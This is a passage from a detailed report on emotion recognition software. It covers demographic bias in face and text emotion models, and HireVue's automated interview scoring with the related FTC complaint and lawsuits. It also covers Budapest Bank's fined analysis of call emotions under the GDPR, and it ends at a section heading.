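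Smiling faces made up 23.4% of the white faces that the models labelled angry, sad, disgusted or contemptuous, compared with 33% of black, 35.2% of Indian, 35.6% of East Asian and 37.7% of Southeast Asian faces given those labels. Latino and Middle Eastern faces did not differ significantly from white faces. The gap between black and white faces was wider for neutral expressions, which made up 51.2% of the negative labels on black faces and 32.7% of those on white faces.

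These percentages are shares of the negative labels, so they depend on how many people in each group were smiling. Suppose a model gives a negative label to 5% of smiling faces and 80% of scowling or sad ones, whatever the person's race. In a group with 600 smiling and 100 scowling or sad faces, 30 of the 110 negative labels fall on smiles, or 27%. In a group with 700 smiling and 75 scowling or sad faces, the figure is 35 of 95, or 37%. A gap as large as the one Khan and Stinson found could therefore arise from a model that mislabels smiles at the same rate for every race. Their result agrees with Rhue's, but it doesn't show how much more likely a smiling black person is to receive a negative label.

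Khan and Stinson also examined 761 training images from the two collections, which supposedly show spontaneous, everyday faces. They judged 46.5% of the AffectNet sample and 35.3% of the RAF-DB sample to be posed. Signs of posing included a recognisable actor, a plain studio background, and a direct gaze under bright artificial light. They also counted smiles without raised cheeks as posed, which is a weak test because so few of the winning judo fighters raised theirs. The percentages don't describe the whole collections, because Khan and Stinson sampled every emotion equally and the collections contain mostly happy faces. Only 4% of the sampled images showed people with the darkest skin tones, too few to check whether annotators had labelled these faces more harshly.

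### Older faces

Age is easier to study than race because researchers have a database built for the purpose. FACES, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin, holds 2,052 studio photographs of 171 adults who posed five emotions and a neutral face. A model's answer counts as correct if it matches the expression the person was asked to make. *Faces or Models?* (Wang, 2026) tested five openly available models on FACES. All five scored lower on people aged 69 to 80 than on people aged 19 to 31, by 11.7 to 15.2 percentage points.

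People also find older faces harder to read. The 154 raters who had checked the database were 8.6 percentage points less accurate on older faces than on young ones, and accuracy fell about as much for older raters as for young ones. But the models' errors were concentrated in particular expressions, as shown in the table, which gives the change in accuracy from young to older faces in percentage points. The table leaves out the answer "surprise", which the human raters could not choose, so its averages differ a little from the range above.

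| Expression | Models trained on AffectNet | Models trained on RAF-DB | Human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | −60.7 | −9.7 | −11.3 |
| Sadness | −10.5 | −1.3 | −12.8 |
| Fear | 0.0 | −37.3 | −1.9 |
| Disgust | −1.3 | −30.5 | −13.1 |
| Anger | +2.2 | −18.7 | −11.4 |
| Happiness | 0.0 | −0.3 | −1.1 |
| All | −11.7 | −16.3 | −8.6 |

The AffectNet models labelled 62% of older people's neutral faces as sad or angry. A camera in a care home would mostly record resting faces, so a program like this, installed to detect low mood, would report distress for much of the day. The models' confidence scores would not always reveal these errors. For the three RAF-DB models, the typical gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.10 to 0.20 on young faces and 0.18 to 0.33 on older ones.

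In 2021, Kim, Bryant and colleagues tested four commercial products on the FACES photographs and found the same pattern: all four did best on young faces and worst on old ones. *Deep Learning-Based Facial Expression Recognition for the Elderly* (2025), a review that describes this test, found only 31 studies of older people in almost ten years of research, and just six of those examined whether age affected accuracy.

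### Faces outside Europe and North America

The evidence on culture is weaker. Singh, Dandapat and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Universality*, assembled 23,934 video clips of people they classed as African, South Asian, East Asian or Caucasian. They trained a separate model for each group and measured the share of each emotion's clips that it identified correctly. Averaged across emotions, this share was 63.1% for Caucasian faces, 60.6% for East Asian, 60.4% for African and 58.3% for South Asian.

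These gaps are small, and differences in the source of the clips may explain them. The African and South Asian clips came from YouTube, while those for the other two groups came from DFEW, a collection of film clips, and film actors may be easier to classify than people on YouTube. The groups also reflect appearance more than culture. Two annotators and a program judged each person's ethnicity from the video, so a Nigerian in Lagos and a Black Londoner would be in the same group. Because each model was trained on its own group, the figures don't measure how well a system trained mostly on Western faces would work in Nairobi.

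Two other comparisons suggest larger gaps. In *Modeling Cultural Bias in Facial Expression Recognition with Adaptive Agents* (2025), software reached an F1 of about 0.70 on Western faces and 0.58 on JAFFE, a set of Japanese faces. But JAFFE consists of photographs of ten women taken in the 1990s, and the paper acknowledges that their lower contrast may partly explain the gap. *Affective-CARA* (2025) reports F1 scores for Qwen2.5-Omni, a general-purpose model, of 0.78 on Western material and between 0.52 and 0.61 on material from four other regions. The paper promotes a competing method, which makes Qwen's low scores less persuasive.

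### Names and dialects

Researchers can test text-based systems for bias without knowing what anyone felt, by changing one word in a sentence and comparing the results. In *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems* (2018), Svetlana Kiritchenko and Saif Mohammad gave 219 systems from a research contest 8,640 English sentences, many of which differed only in a person's name or gender. Several systems consistently assigned slightly more intense emotion to one race or gender, even when the sentences were otherwise identical. The sentences were artificial, however, so the test does not capture differences in how real groups of people write.

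In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025) used real messages to study African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a variety of English with its own rules, such as leaving out "is" in "she a nurse". They sampled 875 tweets from 2.7 million posted in Los Angeles between 2010 and 2014. About half of the sample was rich in AAVE features, and only African American annotators who spoke the dialect decided the labels for that half.

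SpanEmo, a popular research model, had a false positive rate for anger of 60% on the AAVE tweets and 25% on the others. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI language model, had an average rate of 12%, but its rate was 2.8 times as high for AAVE. It also missed joy four times as often in AAVE. Rewording the instructions or adding examples made little difference to the language models' overall accuracy. Across the city, the software predicted more anger in neighbourhoods with more African American residents, so using such tools to measure public opinion could mislead.

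The exact figures are somewhat uncertain. Dorn and colleagues counted SpanEmo as detecting an emotion whenever its score reached 0.05, and a stricter threshold would have lowered both of its rates. One or two people labelled each AAVE tweet, compared with an average of 3.4 for the other tweets, so some of the gap may come from the labelling. The annotators were judging other people's tweets and could not know whether the writers had been angry. GPT-4o-mini is now an old model, and its successors may do better.

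### Disability

None of these audits reported results by disability, although several conditions alter the movements and sounds that the software measures. Parkinson's disease often reduces facial movement, so a person can be amused while their face barely changes. Facial paralysis may leave only one side of the mouth able to rise, so a smile can resemble the textbook expression of contempt. Some autistic people's expressions differ in form or timing from what other people expect. A deaf person's speech may have unusual pitch and rhythm. People who use American Sign Language lower their brows to ask "who" or "where", a movement that emotion software associates with anger.

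All of this gives good reason to expect errors, but it doesn't show how common they are. AffectNet has no demographic labels, so nobody can use it to calculate an error rate for people with facial paralysis. A program can roughly estimate age or apparent race from a photograph and add those labels afterwards, but it cannot do the same for autism or deafness.

In *Facial Analysis Systems and Down Syndrome*, Rondina, Vinci and colleagues (2025) tested two commercial face analysis tools, Amazon's Rekognition and Clarifai, on 200 photographs of people with the syndrome and 200 of people without it. They tested sex, age and general image labels, not emotion recognition. Both tools identified 85% of the males with Down syndrome as male, compared with 94% and 97% of the other males. The tools also mistook adults with the syndrome for children more often than they did other adults.

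The comparison somewhat favoured the people without Down syndrome, whose pictures Rondina and colleagues had picked for quality from a collection of famous faces. The pictures of people with Down syndrome came from web searches and stock photo sites. Even so, a tool that mistakes a man with Down syndrome for a boy was clearly trained on faces unlike his, and there is little reason to trust its reading of his emotions.

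Overall accuracy can almost completely hide failures in small groups. If a system is wrong about every member of a group that makes up 1% of the population, but right about 90% of everyone else, its overall accuracy is still 89.1%. The errors also affect the same people each time, so averaging many recordings, which reduces random mistakes, won't help someone whose smile the software never recognises.

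### Where the gaps come from

The most familiar cause of unequal error rates is unequal representation in the training data. *Biased Heritage* (Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and colleagues, 2025) used a program to estimate the race and sex of the people in AffectNet's training images. The program classed 68% as white, 7% as black and 1.4% as Southeast Asian. Men and women appear in almost equal numbers overall, but the balance differs by emotion. Annotators had labelled 12.7% of the men angry but only 4.9% of the women, and women made up 60% of the happy faces. A model trained on these images can learn to treat a man's face as a sign of anger.

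Dominguez-Catena and colleagues tested which type of imbalance in training data does more harm. They built subsets of AffectNet in which every group had the same number of images for each emotion, then removed images to create imbalances of known size. In some versions, a group was scarce or plentiful across all emotions. In others, it was scarce or plentiful only among happy faces, or its share rose among angry faces and fell among sad ones. They trained 198 models and tested each on AffectNet's own test images.

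A link between a group and an emotion in the training data affected the models far more than the group's overall numbers did. Across all the experiments, the strength of the link had a rank correlation of 0.70 with one standard measure of unfairness, the difference between groups in how often the model gives each label. The overall numbers had almost no correlation with any of the unfairness measures. When only these numbers varied, however, one measure had a correlation of 0.83 with them.

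In the same data, AffectNet's annotators gave the label "angry" to 8.8% of the faces that the program classed as black and to 8.8% of those it classed as white. A difference in how often the label was applied is therefore unlikely to explain racial gaps in models trained on these images.

Equal shares do not rule out bias among the raters, however, because the black people in the pictures may have scowled less. Such bias is a second source of error, and adding data will not reduce it if the new labels come from similar raters. Khan and Stinson cite research in which people judged faces more negatively when they saw the person as belonging to another race, and research in which observers were more likely to see anger in black children than in white children.

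Dorn and colleagues found something similar in text. Annotators who did not speak African American Vernacular English (AAVE) saw more disgust in the AAVE tweets than annotators who did, and swear words influenced the non-speakers' labels more. Some models had a false positive rate for anger more than twice as high on AAVE. One of them was trained on GoEmotions, whose raters were all from India and had probably seen little of the dialect.

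Some of the gap comes from real differences in expression. Wang trained a simple classifier that used only the positions of 68 points on the face, so wrinkles and skin tone could not directly affect its results. It still scored 8.3 points lower on older faces, close to the human raters' drop of 8.6. *Is Micro-expression Ethnic Leaning?* (2025) reports that Asian and non-Asian people raised the corners of their lips in much the same way during very brief expressions, but differed in how strong their movements were and which parts of the face moved. The division into Asian and non-Asian people is crude, and the paper acknowledges that it simplifies.

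In Wang's data, differences in how hard people found each photograph accounted for 29% of the AffectNet models' extra errors on older people's neutral faces, but almost none of the RAF-DB models' extra errors on older people's expressions of anger, disgust and fear. By this rough estimate, most of the age gap on these expressions came from the models.

### Balanced data and fairness training

Developers often reply that better data or training can fix such gaps, and research on age partly supports them. Wang kept each network's learned features fixed and retrained only the last layer, which turns those features into an emotion. Models trained on photographs of 36 young people were 11 to 21 points worse on older faces, but the gap was at most about four points when the training photographs showed 36 older people instead. A mixture of 18 young and 18 older people gave most of the benefit. This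 remedy is easy to apply, although the training and test photographs came from the same studio. Outside the studio, other factors can matter more than age. For example, cropping the pictures slightly more loosely lowered the RAF-DB models' scores by 26 to 44 points even on young faces.

Gaya-Morey, Sanchez-Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the gap in FER*, changed the training instead. They had a program estimate the age of everyone in AffectNet and gave each image the weight

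weight = images in the smallest group / images in this image's group

where a group is one combination of emotion and age band. If the smallest group has 100 images and another has 10,000, each image in the larger one counts for a hundredth as much. With their best model, the gap in F1 between adults under 60 and older people fell from 0.092 to 0.038, and both age groups did better than before. With a smaller model the gap shrank by a similar amount, but about half of the change came from worse results for the younger adults. A company that advertises a narrower gap should therefore also say what happened to each group's score.

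Balancing a dataset can mean discarding most of its images when a group is scarce. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues found only 173 disgusted East Asian faces in AffectNet, so their racially balanced version could keep only 173 disgusted faces from any group. They had to leave out Indian and Southeast Asian people altogether, and kept 74,550 of 282,853 images. Balance also doesn't guarantee equal results. *Faces of Fairness* (Hosseini, Pourramezan Fard and Mahoor, 2025) reviews earlier work in which gaps persisted after researchers had corrected the data. In the paper's own comparison of seven models, the large models ViT and CLIP were the most biased, although they were often at least as accurate as the rest.

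Another approach is to tell the software which group a person belongs to. Singh and colleagues raised their average score from 54.2% to 61.7% by adjusting the model to each group's typical facial movements. But the system then has to know or guess a person's ethnicity before it can assign an emotion. Many customers could not defend this, and many people would resent it. For text, Dorn and colleagues tested Latimer, a version of GPT-4o-mini further trained on folk tales, oral histories and local publications. Its false positive rate for anger was 2.6 times as high on AAVE tweets as on others, only slightly better than the ratio of 2.8 for the original GPT-4o-mini.

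### Equal agreement with biased labels

Most of these remedies aim for equal agreement with a set of labels. If the labels are biased, a model can reach this goal and still make more mistakes about one group than another. Suppose two groups have 1,000 people each, and 100 people in each group say they are angry. Raters spot 80 of the 100 in each group. They also wrongly label as angry 5% of the calm people in group A and 15% of those in group B.

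| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who say they are angry | 100 | 100 |
| People whom the raters label angry | 125 | 215 |
| **Program that copies the raters** | | |
| Agreement with the labels | 100% | 100% |
| Calm people wrongly flagged | 45 (5%) | 135 (15%) |
| **Program that matches what people say** | | |
| Agreement with the labels | 93.5% | 84.5% |
| Calm people wrongly flagged | 0 | 0 |

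An auditor who had only the raters' labels would judge the first program fair, even though it wrongly flags three times as many calm people in group B. The second program, which makes no mistakes, would appear nine points less accurate on group B. Training it to close that gap would cause it to make mistakes.

Audits probably miss some bias in practice because the annotators share it. Dorn and colleagues found that, on joy, anger and disgust, the better models agreed more closely with annotators from outside the African American Vernacular English (AAVE) community than with those inside it. An audit that used only the outsiders' labels would therefore have made these models look better on AAVE than one that used the insiders' labels. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues scored their models against AffectNet's labels, so they could detect unequal agreement with the annotators but not a bias that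 the annotators shared.

An auditor can avoid using emotion labels by requiring the software to flag the same share of each group as angry. This assumes that the groups are equally angry, which may be false of passengers on two different flights, and the software could meet the requirement while flagging the wrong people in each group. Posed photographs also avoid the need for raters, but they test only whether the software recognises a pose. To find out whether a system is equally accurate about feelings across groups, auditors have to ask enough people in each group what they felt and compare their answers with the output.

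## HireVue and the scoring of video job interviews

HireVue, a Utah company, sells software that lets employers interview job applicants by video without an interviewer. Applicants get preset questions and a little time to prepare, then record their answers. By early 2021 the company had hosted more than 19 million video interviews for over 700 customers, according to *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening*, an article from SHRM, an American association of personnel managers. HireVue said most customers bought only the recording platform. Others added HireVue Assessments, which scored the answers automatically and, until 2020, could base part of the score on the applicant's face.

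### What the software took from an interview

*In re HireVue*, by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group, collects the company's descriptions of its product. HireVue said it took "tens of thousands of data points" from each interview, including the applicant's intonation, inflection and "emotions". Facial expressions accounted for 10% to 30% of the score and language for the rest. A model used these measurements to predict how well the applicant would do in the job. HireVue said its assessments would reveal cognitive ability, psychological traits, emotional intelligence and social aptitudes. Applicants could not see their scores. HireVue's chief executive, Kevin Parker, told SHRM that employers generally saw applicants grouped into tiers by their likelihood of success.

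HireVue customised its models for particular jobs at particular companies. It began by analysing the role and, by its own account, used data from the employer's top performers. Lindsey Zuloaga, its chief data scientist, said the software had evaluated facial muscle movements such as smiling or furrowing the brow. Such a model does not have to identify an emotion. If an airline's best cabin staff smiled more in their interviews, the model could award points for smiling whether or not the applicant was happy. It would also reproduce the employer's past preferences. If an employer had never hired a deaf person, the model would have no deaf top performers to learn from.

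HireVue may also have used emotion labels as inputs. In *Baker v. CVS Health Corporation* (2023), a Massachusetts lawsuit, an applicant's lawyers alleged that HireVue sent interview videos to Affectiva, an emotion recognition company, and used Affectiva's technology to track eleven qualities, including anger, contempt, joy and smirks. Part of their evidence was a set of slides from a 2016 developer event, which does not show how long any such arrangement lasted.

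### EPIC's complaint and the end of facial analysis

On 6 November 2019 EPIC asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, to act against HireVue. It accused the company of deceptively denying that it used facial recognition. The FTC's definition of facial recognition includes software that predicts expression or emotion from the geometry of a face, so by that definition the denial was false. But HireVue's statement to applicants, which EPIC quoted in its complaint (held by the AI Incident Database), ended with the words "for identity recognition purposes". Most people take facial recognition to mean identifying someone, which was not what EPIC objected to.

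EPIC's charge of unfairness did not depend on a definition. American law treats a practice as unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that other benefits do not outweigh. EPIC argued that applicants were losing jobs because of secret, unproven algorithms, and that they could not opt out or meaningfully challenge the result. This was the better argument, but HireVue and its customers held the evidence for it. MIT Technology Review noted at the time that bias in hiring tools was very hard to prove because most companies would not release their data or explain their algorithms. The FTC never announced a case against HireVue.

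In January 2021 HireVue (2021) published an audit of its algorithms and disclosed that it had stopped analysing faces. SHRM dates the change to March 2020, four months after EPIC's complaint. The company's release, in a copy kept by HireVue's subsidiary Modern Hire, refers only to removing visual analysis from "all of its new assessments", so it is unclear how long older ones kept it. HireVue said software had become so much better at analysing language that visual analysis "no longer significantly added value". Parker also told SHRM that the visual component "wasn't worth the concern it was causing people". EPIC (2021) pointed out that the announcement came a year after its complaint.

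Zuloaga gave a more specific explanation. Facial movements did correlate with performance in some customer-facing jobs, she said, but what people say and what their faces do often align closely. A signal can therefore predict performance on its own and still be useless alongside another. For two predictors, the combined correlation R with performance is given by

R² = (a² + b² − 2abc) / (1 − c²)

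where a is the correlation of the words with performance, b is that of the face with performance, and c is the correlation between words and face. Suppose, for illustration, that a is 0.30, b is 0.15 and c is 0.50. R² is then 0.0675 / 0.75 = 0.09, so R is 0.30, exactly what the words achieve alone. If words and faces were unrelated (c = 0), adding the face would raise R to about 0.34.

HireVue's reason for dropping facial scoring was commercial and concerned added value. The company did not concede that the scoring had been unfair or scientifically unsound. Merve Hickok, a lecturer on AI ethics, told SHRM that nobody had independently validated facial analysis as a predictor of job success.

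HireVue commissioned the audit from O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing, which concluded that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". The audit covered one representative use, a set of ready-made assessments for early-career applicants, and the auditors said it was not a comprehensive review of the company's algorithms.

### Scoring the transcript

HireVue initially kept scoring applicants' intonation after it halted facial analysis, according to Wired's *Job Screening Service Halts Facial Analysis of Applicants* (2021). Zuloaga described pauses and tone of voice as small factors that the company was reviewing for bias. Parker said HireVue mainly assessed the content of the answers and did not analyse accent or diction.

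By March 2022, HireVue scored answers from their transcripts, according to a company summary (HireVue, 2022). Software from another company, Rev.AI, transcribed each answer. A language model adapted from one that Google researchers had released processed the transcript, and a regression (a formula fitted to past examples) produced the score. HireVue had trained the system on more than 125,000 ratings that its own interviewers had given to over 30,000 earlier answers. The company said the tools did not assess visual information.

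What applicants say is more clearly related to most jobs than how their faces move. An applicant for a manager's post who explains how to deal with a frequently late employee is at least discussing the work. But the system is again trained on annotators' labels, so a high score predicts how HireVue's interviewers would rate the answer, not how well the applicant would do the job.

### What validation for hiring requires

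The most direct evidence that a hiring test is valid is a correlation between applicants' scores and their later job performance. Ideally, an employer scores a group of applicants, hires without looking at the scores, waits perhaps a year, and compares the scores with sales, error rates or supervisors' ratings. Few employers will do this, because it means hiring people the test would have rejected. They often test current staff instead, or follow only the applicants who passed. Both methods leave out most of the people who would have scored badly, which usually makes the correlation weaker than it would be among all applicants.

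A model that draws on thousands of measurements can also seem much more accurate than it is. Suppose software takes 10,000 measurements from each interview and an employer has performance records for 200 staff. Even if none of the measurements is related to performance, about 500 will correlate with it by chance at the usual 5% significance level. A model built from those 500 would fit the 200 staff closely but would not predict how the next applicant would perform. Developers therefore have to test a model on people whose records they did not use to build it, and preferably at another employer as well.

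Vendors have published far more about fairness and process than about this kind of evidence. HireVue's explainability statements describe how its software works, and in 2023 the company announced another outside bias audit, by DCI Consulting Group. A bias audit compares results between groups, so a system that picked applicants at random would pass.

HireVue's researchers and academic colleagues published a validation study in the *Journal of Applied Psychology* in 2024. The automated scores had an average correlation of 0.66 with interviewers' ratings, but only 0.24 with outcomes at five organisations. If scores and performance both follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.24 means that about 58% of applicants in the top half by score would also be in the top half by performance, compared with 50% by chance. Correcting for unreliable performance ratings would raise the correlation somewhat.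 Scores with this accuracy are useful to a company hiring thousands of people, but they are a weak basis for confidence about any one applicant.

Parker defended the product largely on the grounds of consistency. Some customers interviewed thousands of people a day across hundreds of shops, and he argued that human interviewers could not treat them all alike. Asking everyone the same questions makes interviews better predictors, but an employer can do that without software that scores the answers. Scoring everyone the same way also has little value if the software responds to the wrong things.

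### Glasses, a headscarf and a bookshelf

In February 2021 reporters at the Bavarian public broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk published a test of a different product, made by the Munich start-up Retorio. The software used a short video to score personality traits such as openness and conscientiousness. The reporters had an actor give the same answers in different outfits. Her scores changed when she put on glasses or a headscarf. Scores also changed when a picture or a bookshelf appeared in the background.

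The actor's personality could not have changed with the furniture, so the reporters did not need to know what it was. This makes such tests easy to run and hard to dismiss, although this one covered a single product and an actor cannot repeat a performance exactly. Retorio replied that such factors also play a part in ordinary interviews. That is surely true, but employers buy this software largely to avoid interviewers' snap judgements. An applicant with a spare room and a bookcase also has an advantage over one who records in a shared bedroom.

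### Pass rates and the four-fifths guideline

American employers often check a hiring test with the four-fifths guideline, which federal agencies adopted in 1978. The employer divides one group's pass rate by that of the group with the highest rate. A result below 0.80 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, and the employer may then have to show that the test is valid for the job.

Suppose 1,000 qualified people from each of two groups apply, and an interview filter wrongly rejects 10% of group A and 25% of group B.

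| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrongly rejected | 100 | 250 |
| Pass rate | 90% | 75% |

The ratio is 75 / 90, or 0.83, which satisfies the guideline, although group B has 2.5 times as many wrongful rejections. The guideline is easy to satisfy here because the filter passes most people. With pass rates of 4% and 3%, the ratio would be 0.75 and the filter would fail the guideline, even though the rejection rates, 96% and 97%, would be almost the same.

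A test that satisfies the guideline can still be unlawful, because the agencies can also count smaller differences that are statistically and practically significant. A gap of 15 points between two groups of 1,000 easily meets that standard. However, federal enforcement has weakened. HR Dive reported in 2025 that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the federal law on job discrimination, had withdrawn its AI guidance, although the law still applied. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, describes a federal memo from June 2026 arguing that enforcement based on unequal results contradicts the job discrimination law.

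### The lie detector suit in Massachusetts

Brendan Baker applied to the pharmacy chain CVS for a supply chain job in January 2021, took a HireVue interview and was not hired. He sued CVS, but not HireVue, under a Massachusetts law that forbids employers to give applicants a lie detector test. The law defines such a test as any device or written examination used "for the purpose of purporting to assist in" detecting deception or judging a person's honesty. Because of the word "purporting", the definition depends on what the seller or user claims, so a device that cannot detect lies may still be an illegal lie detector.

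Baker's lawyers relied on HireVue's own marketing and patents. A company blog suggested that video interviews could "scale your lie detection" and "screen out embellishers". A HireVue patent listed honesty and integrity among the qualities an interview might cover, and applicants could face questions such as what they would do if they saw someone cheating. This evidence does not prove that the software scored Baker's honesty. Employers have always asked about integrity, and treating every such question as a lie detector under the law would outlaw many ordinary interviews. The allegation that HireVue was still using Affectiva's technology is also hard to reconcile with the company's account of dropping visual analysis in early 2020, unless CVS was using an older assessment.

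Baker also complained that CVS's application form lacked the notice of the ban that the law requires on every application, whether or not the employer uses a lie detector. Nobody had tried to enforce this rule for nearly 40 years, according to Jones Day's *Lie Detector Notice Requirement Spawns Suits in Massachusetts* (2024). Judge Patti Saris refused CVS's request to dismiss the claim, New England Biz Law Update (2024) reported. In the court's view, according to the law firm Verrill, the missing notice had deprived Baker of an informed choice about taking the interview.

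The case ended in July 2024, when Baker settled his individual claims, according to Mealey's *Man, CVS Settle Claims Employment Interview Included Undisclosed AI Lie Detector* (2024). The terms are confidential, and no court decided whether a HireVue interview is a lie detector test. Baker had sought at least $500 per violation for every applicant in a proposed class that he believed numbered in the thousands. The potential damages help explain why others have since brought similar suits.

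### Face geometry and consent in Illinois

Six Illinois residents sued HireVue in January 2022 under the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act, which requires companies that collect certain biometric data, including scans of "face geometry", to obtain consent and publish a schedule for deleting the data. HireVue could be liable if it had measured the applicants' faces without meeting these requirements, even if its software scored them accurately and did not infer emotions.

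Bloomberg Law's *HireVue Attempts to Escape Biometrics Suit Over AI Interviews* (2022) reports that HireVue argued it had collected no visual data in nine of the ten interviews in the complaint. A former executive told the court that only one of the six people had taken an interview that used HireVue Assessments. HireVue also argued that the law did not apply to data stored outside Illinois, and that an exemption for financial institutions covered its work for a health insurer.

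In *Deyerler v. HireVue, Inc* (2024), Judge Jeremy Daniel let most of the case proceed because several of these arguments depended on disputed facts. He dismissed the claim that HireVue had profited from biometric data because the applicants had alleged only that it profited from selling software, according to Bloomberg Law's *HireVue Stuck With Proposed Illinois Biometric Data Class Action* (2024). In late 2025, he rejected another attempt to dismiss the case. The three remaining applicants dropped the suit by agreement with HireVue in January 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Job Seekers Drop HireVue Lawsuit Over Biometric Data Collection* (2026), before any court had established what the software had collected from them.

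One of HireVue's arguments was that a more specific Illinois law, the Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act, displaced the biometric one. The act took effect in January 2020 and was the first of its kind in the United States. Before using AI to analyse a video interview, an employer must tell the applicant, explain how the AI works and what general characteristics it evaluates, and obtain consent. The employer must also delete the video within 30 days if the applicant asks. Judge Daniel rejected HireVue's argument, finding nothing to suggest that legislators had meant to replace the earlier law, so companies may have to obey both.

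The difference matters because the biometric law lets individuals sue for at least $1,000 per violation, while the interview law sets no penalty. HireVue has publicly supported the interview law, which gives applicants little protection because people who need the job have little real choice about consenting. The law bars employers from using AI to evaluate applicants who refuse, but does not require employers to offer them another kind of interview. It also does not require any evidence that the analysis works.

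### The complaint over Intuit's use of HireVue

In March 2025 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and its partners filed a *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025) on behalf of D.K., a Deaf Pawnee woman who had worked several tax seasons for the software company Intuit. The case did not concern faces. D.K. had led a team of about 400 tax associates and earned a bonus every year. In 2024 her manager encouraged her to apply for a promotion, which required a HireVue interview with about a dozen video questions.

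D.K. asked Intuit for a human captioner. Intuit told her she could turn on subtitles in HireVue's software. According to the ACLU, the option was missing and she had to rely on less accurate automatic captions from her web browser. Intuit rejected her and later advised her to give more concise answers and "practice active listening".

The ACLU argued that errors could accumulate from one stage of HireVue's software to the next. Speech recognition turns the applicant's answer into text, and another model then scores the text. If the transcript is wrong, the score is based on something the applicant didn't say. The complaint cites research in which several speech recognition systems got half the words wrong on average for deaf and hard of hearing speakers. At Intuit, software that checked whether staff followed a script on customer calls had already given D.K. low marks because it misheard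 her, and Intuit had responded by taking her off the phones.

HireVue's chief executive, Jeremy Friedman, told HR Dive that the complaint was "entirely without merit" because Intuit had not used an AI-based assessment. Intuit also rejected the allegations and said it provided reasonable accommodations to all candidates. The ACLU's evidence that software had scored D.K. is mostly indirect. For example, D.K. inferred from the feedback email's generic wording and sender's address that HireVue's system had written it. If Friedman is right, the argument about speech recognition mostly fails for this interview. The claim about captions would still stand, because federal disability law can require an employer to make an interview accessible whether a person or software scores it.

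The ACLU filed the complaint with the Colorado Civil Rights Division and the EEOC, alleging discrimination based on disability and race under federal and state law. Neither agency had announced a finding by December 2026.

### What vendors promise and applicants experience

In *Emotion AI will not fix the workplace* (2025), published in the magazine *Interactions*, Nazanin Andalibi of the University of Michigan reviews her group's research on emotion recognition at work. For one study, the group analysed public material from 229 vendors. The vendors promised unbiased hiring, a better fit between people and jobs, and knowledge of who future employees truly are.

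The group also interviewed 14 American job seekers who had taken such interviews. They worried that the software would misread them, that companies would sell or leak the results, and that the systems favoured conventional behaviour, such as more smiling from women. Some felt they had to display emotions that seemed unnatural but might earn a better score. The software may therefore encourage applicants to put on an act, although it is sold as revealing the real person. The only thing the job seekers appreciated was being able to record answers remotely at a convenient time, which does not require AI.

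Fourteen people are too few to show how common these reactions are. In *What's Privacy Good for?*, Gajavalli, Koizumi and Hasan (2025) asked 400 students about 14 possible harms from AI that infers personal data, such as personality or emotional state, to make decisions in education or hiring. Many expected stereotyping, discrimination or manipulation when software used demographic data or personality traits. Women, older students and non-white students were generally more concerned. Because the systems were hypothetical, the students were describing fears rather than harm they had experienced.

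### Emotion in interview products in 2026

It is unclear how many interview products still infer emotion. HireVue, the best-known vendor, has moved to scoring words, but American law does not require vendors to list their products or disclose what those products infer. Terms such as "enthusiasm" and "confidence" do not reveal the method, since software could derive them from a smile, a tone of voice or a transcript. Sellers in Europe have a strong reason to stop analyzing faces and voices, because the European Commission interprets the EU's ban on emotion recognition at work as covering recruitment. HireVue's *2025 Explainability Statement* (2025) describes the company as a "provider" under the same law.

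Some hiring products test whether applicants can recognise emotions, rather than analysing the applicants' own faces. In October 2026 the ACLU (2026) asked California's Civil Rights Department to investigate Criteria Corporation over several hiring tests, including one called Emotify. Emotify asks applicants to match pictures of facial expressions to emotions, and Criteria presents the result as a measure of emotional intelligence. The ACLU argues that the test closely resembles clinical tests for autism and may exclude autistic people who could do the job well. It also says that state and federal law prohibit such medical inquiries before a job offer. An applicant who thinks a scowling person might be concentrating could lose marks, even though that answer is often right.

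## Budapest Bank and the monitoring of workers and callers

A call-centre agent can spend the whole working day on recorded calls, while a job applicant may record one video interview. The best documented case of software searching such calls for emotion is Budapest Bank's. On 8 February 2022 the Hungarian data protection authority (NAIH) fined the bank 250 million forints (about €650,000) for breaching the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It is the largest of 75 Hungarian fines in the database behind Enforcement Tracker's *Budapest Bank Zrt*, and the 216th largest of 3,051 overall.

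### What the software did with each call

The authority learned about the software during another case and opened an investigation in 2021. According to its English summary, *Data protection issues arising in connection with the use of Artificial Intelligence* (EDPB, 2022), the bank recorded every customer service call, and each night the software searched the new recordings for keywords and estimated the callers' emotional states. It then ranked customers by how likely they were to be dissatisfied or angry. Employees used the ranking to decide whom to call back and ask what had gone wrong.

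The software also measured silences, interruptions, speed, volume and tone, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Budapest Bank stung with fine for carrying out emotional AI analysis incorrectly* (2022). It stored the results with the recording for 45 days. The bank said the system held no identifiable personal data, but the authority disagreed because each call had a number that linked it to the customer.

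The bank also used these results to rate its staff's work and make them more efficient, according to another law firm, CMS, in *Hungary data authority issues heavy fine for the use of AI voice*. The two uses need very different levels of accuracy. Suppose 2,000 customers call in a day, 100 of them end up dissatisfied, and the bank has time to call 50 back. Choosing at random would reach two or three of the dissatisfied customers. If the software's top 50 includes 15 of them, the bank reaches six times as many. The other 35 customers had no complaint, but each of them only gets a short and slightly puzzling phone call.

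Errors matter more when the score concerns an employee. Suppose two equally good agents each take 1,000 calls. One handles blocked cards and gets 300 angry callers, while the other opens new accounts and gets 50. If the software flags 60% of angry calls and 10% of the rest, the first agent gets 250 flags and the second 125. Collecting more calls would not close the gap, because it comes from the kind of calls each agent takes and not from chance. A manager would have to compare agents who handle similar calls, and even then the flags would reflect the callers' moods as well as the agents' skill.

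### What callers were told, and the duties the bank breached

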